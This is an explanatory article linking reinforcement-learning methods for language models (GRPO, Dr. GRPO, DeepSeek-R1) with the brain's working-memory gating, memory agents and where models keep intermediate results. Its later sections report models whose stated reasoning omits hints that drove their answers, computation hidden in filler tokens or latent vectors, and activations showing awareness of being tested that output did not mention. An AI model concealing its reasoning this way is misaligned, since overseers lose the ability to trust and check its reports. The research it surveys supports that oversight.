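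DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO by training a 16-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at its default of 0.95, but nearly as well with λ at 1, which suggests that the critic's predictions partway through a response hurt training more than they helped. *DeepSeek-R1* offers the plausible explanation that a model that checks its work may later contradict what it wrote, so a partial response is a poor predictor of the final reward. This was a single comparison on a fairly small model, and critics might still help to divide credit among tokens. But GRPO got similar results without a second large network to train and store.

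### Disputes over the two divisions

Common versions of GRPO also divide each response's contribution by its length. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object both to this and to dividing by the standard deviation.

Dividing by length can lead training to make wrong responses longer, because it penalizes each token less in a long response. If a wrong response has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets four times as large a push in a response of 1,000 tokens as in one of 4,000. Among correct responses, the division favors short ones, whose tokens get a stronger push. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". With this change, wrong responses stopped growing steadily longer, and reasoning performance stayed about the same. They also found the division by length in several popular PPO programs, although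 PPO's formula doesn't include it.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. Bay and Yearick show that the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation if the program divides by it, and to its square if it doesn't. A group with one correct response in eight has about 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, but 44% under Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues consider the extra weight on lopsided groups a bias, because it favors questions that are too easy or too hard. Lambert points out that these groups include the hardest problems, for which a single correct response may be especially valuable. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. But each simulated problem had a single adjustable number in place of a language model, so the simulation mainly illustrates the mathematics.

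Tests on real models don't settle whether dropping the division helps. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that dropping it raised scores by 0.06 on average for an 8-billion-parameter model learning to express its uncertainty. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs with Dr. GRPO, against 52.6% with the standard method. The gain was no larger than the difference between the two runs, and training lasted only 80 steps.

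The group mean introduces a further bias, which remains under either choice. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, any group of eight responses that contains a correct one has a mean of at least 12.5%. So whenever the model can learn from the problem, the baseline overstates its success rate, and the correct response gets too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

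### What DeepSeek-R1 showed

OpenAI's o1 came first, but DeepSeek released its model's weights and described the training in detail. Models had usually learned to reason by imitating worked solutions, many written by people. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero and applied GRPO directly to its base model. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%. According to Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, the training took about 100,000 hours of processor time, or 3.75% of the computation DeepSeek had used for the base model.

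R1-Zero's responses also grew much longer during training. The model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, and it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and took it as evidence that the right incentives are enough for a model to develop advanced strategies by itself.

The rise in accuracy is strong evidence that rewarding final answers can greatly improve reasoning, but the evidence that reward produced the strategies is weaker. Liu and colleagues gave the same base model 500 mathematics problems and found that it already wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reward training. R1-Zero did so more often, but its responses with more self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. The base model's training data had included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers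 written by OpenAI's models. Some of the growth in length may come from the division by length. Accuracy and length also jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning, using each twice. It also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. The finished R1 solved 79.8% of the examination problems, barely more than R1-Zero. The extra stages mostly made the model more useful to people, with large gains on tests of general helpfulness such as ArenaHard, where the score rose from 53.6 to 92.3.

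### Methods in use in 2026

GRPO and its variants are still widely used. In *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) call GRPO a cornerstone of training for reasoning and note that developers now also use it for agents. Published papers are mostly about open models, so they are a weaker guide to how companies train closed ones.

Many of the variants change how the algorithm treats unlikely tokens. *Ring-Zero* (2026) compares four algorithms using the same base model and data. DAPO and another variant, CISPO, strengthen the learning signal from unlikely tokens. CISPO raised rewards fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO, but the faster a method was, the less stable it was and the more prone to a collapse in the variety of what the model wrote. GSPO, which calculates one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token, avoided this collapse but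 gave the model little incentive to write longer chains of thought.

Group size is another open choice. For a fixed total number of responses, larger groups give a better baseline but cover fewer questions. Gong and colleagues show that the best size varies between tasks and during training. Their training program re-estimated it about every 50 steps, and the resulting models did better than models trained with fixed group sizes.

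Developers have also added on-policy distillation, which doesn't use reward in the same way. The model writes a response, and a stronger model, the teacher, supplies its own probabilities for every token in it. Training then moves the first model's probabilities towards the teacher's. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) lists this beside imitation and reinforcement learning as one of the three main ways to train a model after its base training. It requires a teacher that is already better, but it gives feedback on every token, whereas RLVR gives one number for a whole response. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek used it in DeepSeek-V4 to combine several specialist models into one.

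### The match with dopamine

The closest match between these methods and the gating theory is in the learning rule itself. Williams explained the name REINFORCE as an acronym, which Lambert quotes: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". In symbols, next to the rule for a Go cell's synapse in PBWM:

| | Rule | Speed of learning | Signal shared by all connections | Record kept for each connection |
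|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Δw = α × (r − b) × e | α | r − b, the reward minus a baseline | e, how much the weight affected the log probability of the choice |
| Go cell in PBWM | Δw = η × δ × e | η | δ, the reward prediction error | e, a chemical trace of the synapse's part in the choice |

In both rules, every connection receives the same number and multiplies it by a record of its own part in what the system just did.

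For a very simple network, even the records are alike. Suppose a gate opens with probability 0.3 and each of its inputs is either active (1) or silent (0). If the gate opens, REINFORCE gives the connection from each active input an eligibility of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, the same as for the token "six", and the connection from each silent input an eligibility of 0. A synapse could compute its eligibility from its input, the gate's usual tendency to open and whether the gate opened this time. If the gate stays shut, the connection from each active input has an eligibility of −0.3, so a good result makes the gate less likely to open next time. The simple PBWM rule has no such negative value and relies on NoGo cells to learn when to keep the gate shut.

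In a transformer, a weight in an early layer affects the next token only through the layers after it. Its eligibility therefore depends on the weights in those layers too, so backpropagation calculates it by working back from the output. A synapse in the striatum has only the trace left by its own recent activity.

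## Does a language model choose what to remember?

Similar learning rules can train different kinds of decisions. In PBWM, a stripe loses its old item when it takes in a new one, so its gate has to open or stay shut before it is clear which item will matter. A transformer keeps everything in its context, so it can attend to earlier items after the question appears.

### Overwriting and looking back

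A gate with a single slot follows a simple rule:

new contents = g × input + (1 − g) × old contents

where g is 1 if the gate opens and 0 if it stays shut. Suppose the numbers 5, 1 and 3 arrive one after another. If the gate opens only for the first, the slot ends up with 5. If it opens every time, the slot ends up with 3, and nothing the system does later can bring back the 5.

Attention works differently. At each position the network computes three lists of numbers: a key, which works like a label, a value, which carries content, and a query, which determines which labels the position matches. Zheng, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization*, use the standard formula in a model of the brain:

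Attention(q, K, V) = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V

K and V hold the keys and values of all the positions the network can read, and d is the length of a key. The product q Kᵀ gives each position a score for how well its key matches the query. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the values are again 5, 1 and 3, and each key has four entries. The query's score is 4 with the first key and 0 with the other two. Dividing the scores by √4 gives 2, 0 and 0.

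| Value | Weight, if the query matches the first key | Weight, if the query matches the third key |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Result of the read | about 4.4 | about 3.0 |

The result is a blend that gets closer to a single value as the scores move further apart. All three numbers remain available, so a different query gets a different answer.

Although the network doesn't have to select what to store, keeping everything makes it harder to select what to read. With 1,000 irrelevant positions instead of two, the matching position's weight would drop from 0.79 to 0.007. To get back to 0.79, that position's score after the division would have to rise from 2 to about 8.2.

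Zheng and colleagues assign this mechanism to the hippocampus, which stores memories of particular events, rather than to working memory, even though one of them, Randall O'Reilly, helped create PBWM. Their simulated agent looks for a hidden goal in small mazes. A separate network serves as its working memory, and at the end of each trial the agent stores a snapshot of that network's activity under a key. In two of the three experiments, reward trains both the keys and the queries. The agent could then apply what it had learned in one maze to another that had different cues but the same goal location, and it did this better than an agent that searched its memories by raw sensory input. By this account, a language model's context is more like a searchable record of past events than a set of stripes.

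### What happens when there are too few stripes

Gating decisions matter most when there are more items than stripes. Soni and Frank (2025), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, gave PBWM a task that psychologists use to measure how precisely people remember what they see. The model receives two, three or four coloured bars one at a time, each at a different angle. It then receives one of the angles and has to reproduce the matching colour. The reward is larger when the model's answer is closer to the correct colour.

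The simplest version of the model has two stripes. One can store a colour exactly. The other gets its input from a layer that pulls each new colour towards the nearest one already in memory, if the two are similar. Opening that stripe's gate can therefore replace an old colour with a blend of old and new. The blending is built in, but the model learns from reward when to store the result.

A simplified example shows why merging similar colours can reduce error. Suppose there are three colours on a 360° colour wheel, and two of them are 20° apart. A model that merges those two at their midpoint is 10° off on each and exact on the third, so its average error is about 7°. A model that stores two colours exactly has to guess the third. A guess is 90° off on average, so this model's average error is 30°. Merging gives a lower average error for any two colours less than 90° apart.

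With two bars, the ability to merge made the simulated answers slightly less precise and brought no benefit. With three or four bars, the model that could merge guessed less often than a model with two ordinary stripes. It was also better at recalling a colour when the other colours were similar to one another, as one would expect if merging those colours had freed a stripe. Reward made networks trained on two bars slightly more likely to use the exact stripe, and those trained on three or four more likely to use the blended one.

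Extra stripes were a poor substitute for merging. Soni and Frank gave a model without merging eight stripes for four bars, twice as many as it needed. It guessed slightly less often than the two-stripe model that could merge, but its answers were less precise. At recall it opened 2.5 output gates on average, so other colours affected its answer, whereas the two-stripe models opened about 1.1. Rewards for nearly correct answers had strengthened the useless gates along with the useful ones.

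The prefrontal cortex has far more than four stripes, so Soni and Frank suggest that people can hold only three or four items because more are too hard to manage. They call the idea somewhat speculative. The evidence for it is a simulation that starts from random connections, whereas people can do the task from instructions with almost no practice. But the simulation shows that a learner can have plenty of storage and still be unable to use it.

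### Gates in a small transformer

A standard transformer has no gates of this kind, but it may be able to learn something equivalent. The best evidence comes from Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*. They turned the reference-back task into text with two registers, memory slots that exist only in the rules of the task. Each step gives an instruction, a register and a symbol, and the network has to classify the symbol as the same as or different from the one in that register. Suppose register 0 holds symbol 4 and the next step is "store, register 0, symbol 5". The correct answer is "different", and register 0 then holds symbol 5. If the instruction had been "ignore", the register would still hold symbol 4.

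The network consisted almost entirely of two layers with two attention heads each (a head is one copy of the attention mechanism). It trained on 100,000 ten-step sequences, going through them 60 times. The network that Traylor and colleagues analysed then answered every question correctly in 1,000 new sequences. It can't have done this just by checking whether a register had ever held the symbol, because that rule ignores later replacements and gives the right answer only 80% of the time.

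The first layer gathered each step's instruction, register and symbol into a single position, with 85.8% of its attention going to the current step. In the second layer, 70.2% of attention went to the earlier step that had most recently stored a symbol in the right register. Steps marked "store" received 86.8% of that layer's attention, compared with 0.4% for steps marked "ignore". Steps with the right register received 92.5%, compared with 3.3% for those with the wrong one.

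Attention shares alone don't show what causes an answer, so the researchers also used path patching. They ran the network on two sequences that differed by one token, copied one component's activations from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the answer changed, it depended on those activations.

| Token that differed | Component that received the copy | What happened in every test |
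|---|---|---|
| "Store" became "ignore" in the step with the stored symbol | That step's keys in the second layer | Attention moved away from the step |
| The register changed in the same step | The same keys | Attention moved away from the step |
| The register changed in the current question | The query in the second layer | Attention moved to the symbol stored for the other register, and the answer changed to match |

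The keys therefore work like input gates, because they determine whether later steps can retrieve an item and under which register. The queries work like output gates, because they determine which available item affects the answer.

Networks could also do well without gating. Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more networks from different random starting points. Five answered every question correctly, and three of those passed the patching tests perfectly before training was half over. The other 15 still answered at least 94% correctly, but some scored as low as 49% on the patching tests. They had presumably found other strategies, which may be less reliable.

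This is strong evidence that attention can perform selective gating, but it is not evidence that language models learn to gate from reward, because the training supplied the correct answer to every question. The network was also tiny, and the text specified what to store, whereas PBWM has to learn this in tasks such as 1-2-AX.

The biggest difference is that the transformer never had to discard anything. An ignored symbol stayed in the context, but later queries didn't match its key. A replaced symbol, which PBWM would have erased, also stayed there. Its key didn't change, because text can't affect the positions before it, so the network had to find the newest symbol each time it read a register.

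### Interference in long contexts

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about agents built on transformers, noting that transformers have no explicit mechanism for selective forgetting. Old and irrelevant text therefore competes with the text the model needs.

Traylor and colleagues cite a direct test of updating, in which transformers tracked the value of a single register, either 0 or 1, over a long sequence. The models learned the task but struggled with sequences unlike those in training. Overwriting a one-item memory would solve the task completely, so the ability to look back over the whole sequence seems to have been a disadvantage here.

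*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well ordinary models use long texts. Each question required several facts, which the researchers had hidden among irrelevant passages. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, with a nominal limit of a million tokens, answered 60% of the questions correctly when the text was 7,000 tokens long, 50% at 112,000 and none at 896,000. The facts were still in the context, so the model must have failed to find or use them.

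Interference is a likely cause, but models also tend to do worse at lengths that were rare in training. The facts in this test didn't change partway through, so it doesn't measure updating. The models compared date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

### Agents that have to forget

Some language models do have limited room for memory, because engineers run them inside programs that delete text. Yu and colleagues' agent, MemAgent, reads a document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, the model writes a new memory of up to 1,024 tokens, and the program removes the chunk and the old memory. The model answers using only the question and the last memory, so any fact it left out along the way is lost. A verifier checks the answer, and all the memory updates that led to it get the same advantage.

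Without reward training, the same procedure became much less accurate as documents grew longer. The reward-trained model learned on documents of about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 12 chunks, yet it still answered 71% of questions correctly at 3.5 million tokens, after about 700 rewrites. Its average accuracy didn't fall when the researchers put some of the key facts at the start of the document and the rest at the end, even though it had to keep the first facts through nearly every rewrite.

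*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an agent that searches for information over many turns. At each turn the model writes a passage containing its reasoning and the information it is keeping, and the program soon deletes earlier passages and search results. The reward depends only on the task, with no bonus for a compact memory. After training on pairs of questions, the agent got an average of 2.0 answers right when given 16 questions at once, compared with 0.4 for an untrained model of the same size with the same deletions. Both scores are low, and part of the gain probably came from better searching. Reward also worked better than imitation. On single questions, the reward-trained agent answered 41% correctly, compared with 30% for a version trained on transcripts from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

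Unlike PBWM, MemAgent has no gate that can leave its old memory unchanged. The model rewrites its whole memory after every chunk, so it can keep an old fact only by copying it out again. *When to Memorize and When to Stop* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit gate. After each chunk the model writes "yes" or "no", and after a "no" the program leaves the old memory untouched. A second gate lets the model stop reading once it has enough information. With 3-billion-parameter models, accuracy on one difficult retrieval task rose from 44% to 91%, though with 7-billion-parameter models the gains were smaller and less consistent.

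During training, the model was rewarded for its gating decisions as well as its final answers. It received 1 for each correct decision to update or not, and −1 for each wrong one, based on labels that showed which chunks contained evidence. When Sheng and colleagues removed this extra reward, the model updated its memory indiscriminately, even after chunks with nothing useful in them. This is possibly because a needless rewrite does little harm if the model copies its memory accurately, so the final reward does little to discourage it. The extra reward is an important difference from PBWM, which has to learn from the results of its actions when to keep a gate shut.

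Li, Yeh and Li (2026), in *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents*, tested something closer to separate stripes. They first ran MemAgent's procedure without reward training. The model found the right answer about as often in long documents as in short ones, but at 896,000 tokens, fewer than 30% of the answers that had entered the memory were still there at the end. They then split the memory into four blocks and let the model rewrite only one block per chunk, always the one that had gone longest without an update. This raised the share that remained to 74%, with the same total memory.

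Both groups used the same kind of test and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, so their results are roughly comparable:

| How the model handled the text | Source | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 tokens | 896,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in context | Yu and colleagues | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| One memory, no reward training | Li and colleagues | 62% | 42% | 22% |
| Four protected blocks, no reward training | Li and colleagues | 67% | 50% | 50% |
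| One memory, with reward training | Yu and colleagues | 80% | 81% | 76% |

Protected slots help a language model, as they help PBWM, because new information can't damage what is in the other slots. But reward training helped more, even though the trained model had only a quarter as much memory. The training apparently taught the model to preserve facts that its design didn't protect.

Part of the analogy with gating holds again for these agents, because what they store has lasting consequences and reward shapes what they keep. But the surrounding program imposes the memory limit, and engineers can remove it. For instance, the agent in *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) can revisit earlier versions of its memory, so it may be able to recover information it overwrote by mistake.

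The agents also lack PBWM's learned choice of *where* to store something. In Li and colleagues' main design, a fixed rule picks the block. When they had the model pick the block itself, accuracy at 896,000 tokens fell from 50% to 45%, but the model had not been trained to make this choice. They suggest combining protected blocks with training in future work. Adding blocks of 1,024 tokens each improved retention until there were eight, but sixteen did no better than eight. If the model had to learn from reward which block to use, having many blocks might make learning harder, as having eight stripes did in Soni and Frank's simulation.

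## Where does a language model keep its intermediate thoughts?

Agents such as MemAgent store their notes as text. But a transformer also computes many numbers that never appear in its text, and some of them stay available until it finishes generating text. The counterpart of prefrontal working memory could therefore be the written chain of thought, the residual stream, or the cached keys and values from earlier tokens.

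The residual stream begins at each position as a vector that represents the token, and every layer adds to it. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, write out a layer's work in two steps, which in simplified form are

after attention = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

next layer's x = after attention + MLP(after attention)

The MLP is a small network inside the layer that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the program turns the vector into probabilities for the next token, then discards the vector. It keeps the keys and values that each layer computed from the vector, because attention at later positions uses them.

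| | Written chain of thought | Residual stream | Cached keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | Until a program deletes it | While the model processes one token | Usually until the response or conversation ends |
| Can the model overwrite it? | No, it can only add more text | Yes, a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added | No, it can only add entries for new tokens |
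| How much does it hold? | At most about 17 bits per token | Thousands of numbers per token | Keys and values for every layer and every token |
| Who can read it? | People and other models | Later layers, and researchers with special tools | Later tokens in the same model, and researchers with special tools |
| Does reward training act on it directly? | Yes | No, only through the weights | No, only through the weights |

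A token chosen from a vocabulary of about 130,000 conveys at most 17 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. The cache is larger still. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak of 2.71 gigabytes on reasoning tests for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. A text of 32,000 tokens would fit in about 70 kilobytes. Much of the extra room probably holds repeated information.

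The advantage multiplies the log-probabilities of sampled choices, and a standard transformer samples only its tokens. It calculates its activations, so the steps from one hidden vector to the next "expose no action log-probabilities" (*SLPO*, 2026). Reward therefore affects the residual stream and the cache only through the weights that produce them.

### Is a model's memory wiped after every token?

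According to many descriptions of language models, all internal state disappears after each token and only the text carries over. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard, but whose memory resets every ten seconds to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word.

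In normal use, the cached keys and values persist. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) therefore classes the cache as working memory, which becomes long-term memory only if a program stores it and reuses it in later sessions. Levy and colleagues acknowledge the cache but argue that the model could recompute everything in it from the tokens. They are right about a standard transformer that keeps its whole text, because the same tokens and weights give the same keys and values.

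The whiteboard analogy is still misleading. Suppose a model works out that a product is 84 while writing an unrelated word. The person in the room would lose the 84 at the next reset, but the model may still be able to retrieve it from the keys and values at that position. The program can either save those keys and values or recompute them from the text, which determines them without displaying them.

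Once a program removes some of the text, the key-value cache can also hold information that the remaining text doesn't determine. Kontonis and colleagues trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. The program then deletes the block and its keys and values, but keeps the summary's keys and values, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block. A version of Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 66.1% on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics exam. When the researchers left the summaries unchanged but recomputed their keys and values without the blocks, the score fell to 50.8%. Part of the drop may have come from giving the model a kind of cache that was absent from its training.

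To find out what the cache contained, the researchers hid a random five-digit passcode in a block. Although the summary text had nothing to do with the passcode, a small network could predict about 65% of the digits from the summary's keys and values, compared with 10% by guessing. The network could still predict 27% from the next summary, which the model wrote after the block was gone.

DeLise and Cromelin tested for a similar relay in existing models without any extra training. They limited the cache to the latest 512 positions and asked each model for a secret code that had just dropped out of it. With four possible answers to choose from, Mistral 7B was right 97% of the time, Muse Glimmer 100%, and the smallest Qwen model only 32%, not far above chance. The two successful models have layers that always attend to a limited window, so they may have learned to pass information along.

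### Why writing adds computing power

Writing out intermediate results helps so much, even though unwritten results can survive in the cache, because cached information can't move back down through the layers. A later token reads the keys and values of a given layer only when its own computation reaches that layer. A result that first appears at layer 20 is therefore available to later tokens only above layer 20, and a result that first appears at the last layer isn't available to them at all. Writing the result as a token returns it to the first layer, so every layer can use it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the result's depth to zero.

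This matters most when each step of a problem depends on the one before. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone keeps swapping them:

| Move | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap the first and third | C B A D E |
| Swap the second and fifth | C E A D B |
| Swap the first and second | E C A D B |
| Swap the third and fifth | E C B D A |

To write each new row, a model needs only the previous row and the next move, so the work per step stays roughly the same however long the list is. Without the written rows, it has to combine all the moves within a fixed number of layers. It could combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which would take about ten rounds for a thousand moves. But longer lists need more rounds, so a long enough list would need more than the fixed number of layers can carry out.

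Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a task of this kind. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Only the transformers that wrote out the intermediate arrangements could do the task well. Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with T written steps can reproduce any logical circuit with T gates, essentially by writing down the output of one gate at a time.

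Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it can write for an input of n tokens:

- With no steps, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can handle. On standard assumptions in complexity theory, this excludes the cup problem for lists of unlimited length.
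- With a number of steps proportional to log n, it gains little.
- With a number proportional to n, it can imitate any machine that has a fixed set of states and reads its input once, which is enough for the cups.
- With a number that grows as some power of n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Some of these proofs use slightly modified transformers with an idealized form of attention. They show that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them. They also don't require the intermediate tokens to make sense to a human reader.

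### Computation that the text doesn't show

Meaningless tokens can help too. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, ignoring carried digits. It got every answer right when a row of dots came before the answer, and failed without the dots. Each dot gives the network another position to do part of the work, such as adding one pair of items. But a dot doesn't carry a result back to the first layer, so dots allow more parallel work but can't replace the written rows in the cup problem. The transformer learned to use the dots only after training on examples that spelled out the parallel steps.

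Language models released before 2024 gained nothing from such filler, but many newer ones benefit from it without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems without writing out any reasoning. It solved 45% of them, or 51% when the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300. But on a set of arithmetic problems, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%.

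Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined what models compute in these extra positions. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. Another task was to add pairs of numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 and 6). The researchers applied the model's output layer to the residual stream at each dot to see which numbers were encoded there. The first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing.

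They then took a simpler task, with one fact to recall, and copied the keys and values at the dots from one question into another. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. This is good evidence that results the model stores in the cache without writing them out affect its answers, at least on short problems with clear intermediate values.

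Some researchers have removed the tokens from the chain of thought. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a method called Coconut, which feeds the last layer's vector straight back in as the next input. Because the result returns to the first layer, the method in principle adds serial depth just as text does, and each step can carry far more information than a token.

It is less clear that trained models use the vectors this way. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped intermediate steps between unrelated questions in four models. Swapping written steps changed 53% to 75% of the answers, depending on the model. Swapping Coconut's vectors changed 8% to 23% and hardly affected accuracy, so most of the answers can't have depended on them. The models were trained on logic puzzles and tested on multiple-choice questions that may not need many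 steps, and they might rely on the vectors more in harder problems. However, *The Weight of Silence* (2026) found no evidence that a chess-playing model relied on the content of its vectors, before or after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can optimize such vectors directly if the model samples them. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) holds each sampled vector fixed, generates several answers from it, and treats their average reward as the vector's value.

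In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's Astra model but would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, identified the technique as recurrent depth. The term usually means running some layers repeatedly before producing a token. A model that does this can take more serial steps between tokens, so it needs to write fewer of them down, although any fixed number of repeats still limits how many steps it can take between tokens.

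### Does the stated reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

A chain of thought can strongly affect an answer, as the swapping experiment shows, and still leave out other things that affected the answer. Researchers often test for omissions by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that the user favours option C, and checking whether the model switches to C and whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Brauer and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which the rate at which reasoning models reported using a hint was often below 20%, though it was much higher in some settings.

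Models leave things out in ordinary problems too, not just in artificial tests with planted hints. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes "silent error corrections", reported by Arcuschin and colleagues in 2025, in which a model recovers from a mistake without correcting it in the text. Reasoning models may be more faithful than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, did substantially better than models without reasoning training, but it used only one type of hint.

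Stated reasoning seems most reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that support this, along with 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The limit on depth is a plausible explanation. Some intermediate results have to pass through the text when a problem needs more serial steps than the network has layers, but the answer may depend little on the text when the problem needs fewer.

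Even text that a model needs for its computation may not mean what it appears to mean. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but writes each number with 10 added, then subtracts the 10 when it reads the number back. The example shows only that notes can be essential to a calculation and still mislead anyone who takes them literally.

Researchers can also try to read the activations themselves. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a residual stream vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions suggested that the model's activations sometimes represented being in a test when its output didn't mention it. Other methods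 supported the finding. But the training rewards descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding, whether or not they are true, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns against trusting them as explanations because they read like explanations, a mistake also made with chains of thought.

### Firing, silent storage and notes on paper

Neuroscientists also disagree about how the brain stores working memory. In the older account, which PBWM follows, neurons keep firing for as long as a person holds an item in mind. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* traces this account to 1971, when an American and a Japanese laboratory began recording from the prefrontal cortex of macaques and found neurons that fired faster while the animals remembered something. Later experiments found neurons that responded to particular locations and kept firing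 throughout delays of 3 or 6 seconds.

Stokes (2015), in *'Activity-silent' working memory in prefrontal cortex*, argues that a memory can survive without steady firing. On this view, an item temporarily changes how strongly neurons affect one another, and a later signal through the altered network retrieves it. Stokes points out that activity across many neurons changes a great deal during a delay, which is hard to reconcile with a single stable pattern. By contrast, *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* reports that errors are more likely when persistent firing weakens. A lapse of attention could cause both the weaker firing and the errors, so this doesn't prove that the firing stores the memory. Riley and Constantinidis (2016), in *Role of Prefrontal Persistent Activity in Working Memory*, describe another proposal, in which the prefrontal cortex mainly controls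 information that other areas hold.

The cache resembles silent storage. Its keys and values have no effect until a later query matches them, and keeping them takes no further computation. The residual stream is more like neural firing because it currently drives the output, but each vector lasts for only one token. If Stokes is right, the cache may match the brain's storage more closely than PBWM implies, although it still has no input gate to keep a token out.

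The written chain of thought has more in common with notes on paper. Notes last, other people can read them, and reward can train the act of writing them like any other movement. Levy and colleagues reject the comparison because, they argue, notes only supplement a person's memory, whereas tokens are all that a language model carries from one step to the next. The cache makes this difference smaller than they suggest. A person who rereads a note gets the words and whatever they bring to mind, while a model that attends to its earlier text also gets the keys and values stored with it, which can contain information it never wrote down. For example, Kontonis and colleagues recovered passcode digits from the keys and values of unrelated summaries.

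## How is credit for success divided among the steps of a line of thought?

A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, but a verifier usually gives the whole response one number. Suppose a model starts with a 25% chance of solving a problem. Restating the problem leaves that chance unchanged, finding a useful substitution raises it to 80%, making a sign error lowers it to 40%, and catching the error and getting the right answer raises it to 100%. A critic that predicted these chances perfectly could credit each step with the change it made.

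| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Perfect critic, step by step | PPO with a perfect critic and λ = 1 | Group baseline of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Finds the substitution | 0.25 | 0.80 | +0.55 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Makes the sign error | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.75 |
| Corrects it and answers | 0.40 | 1.00 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.75 |

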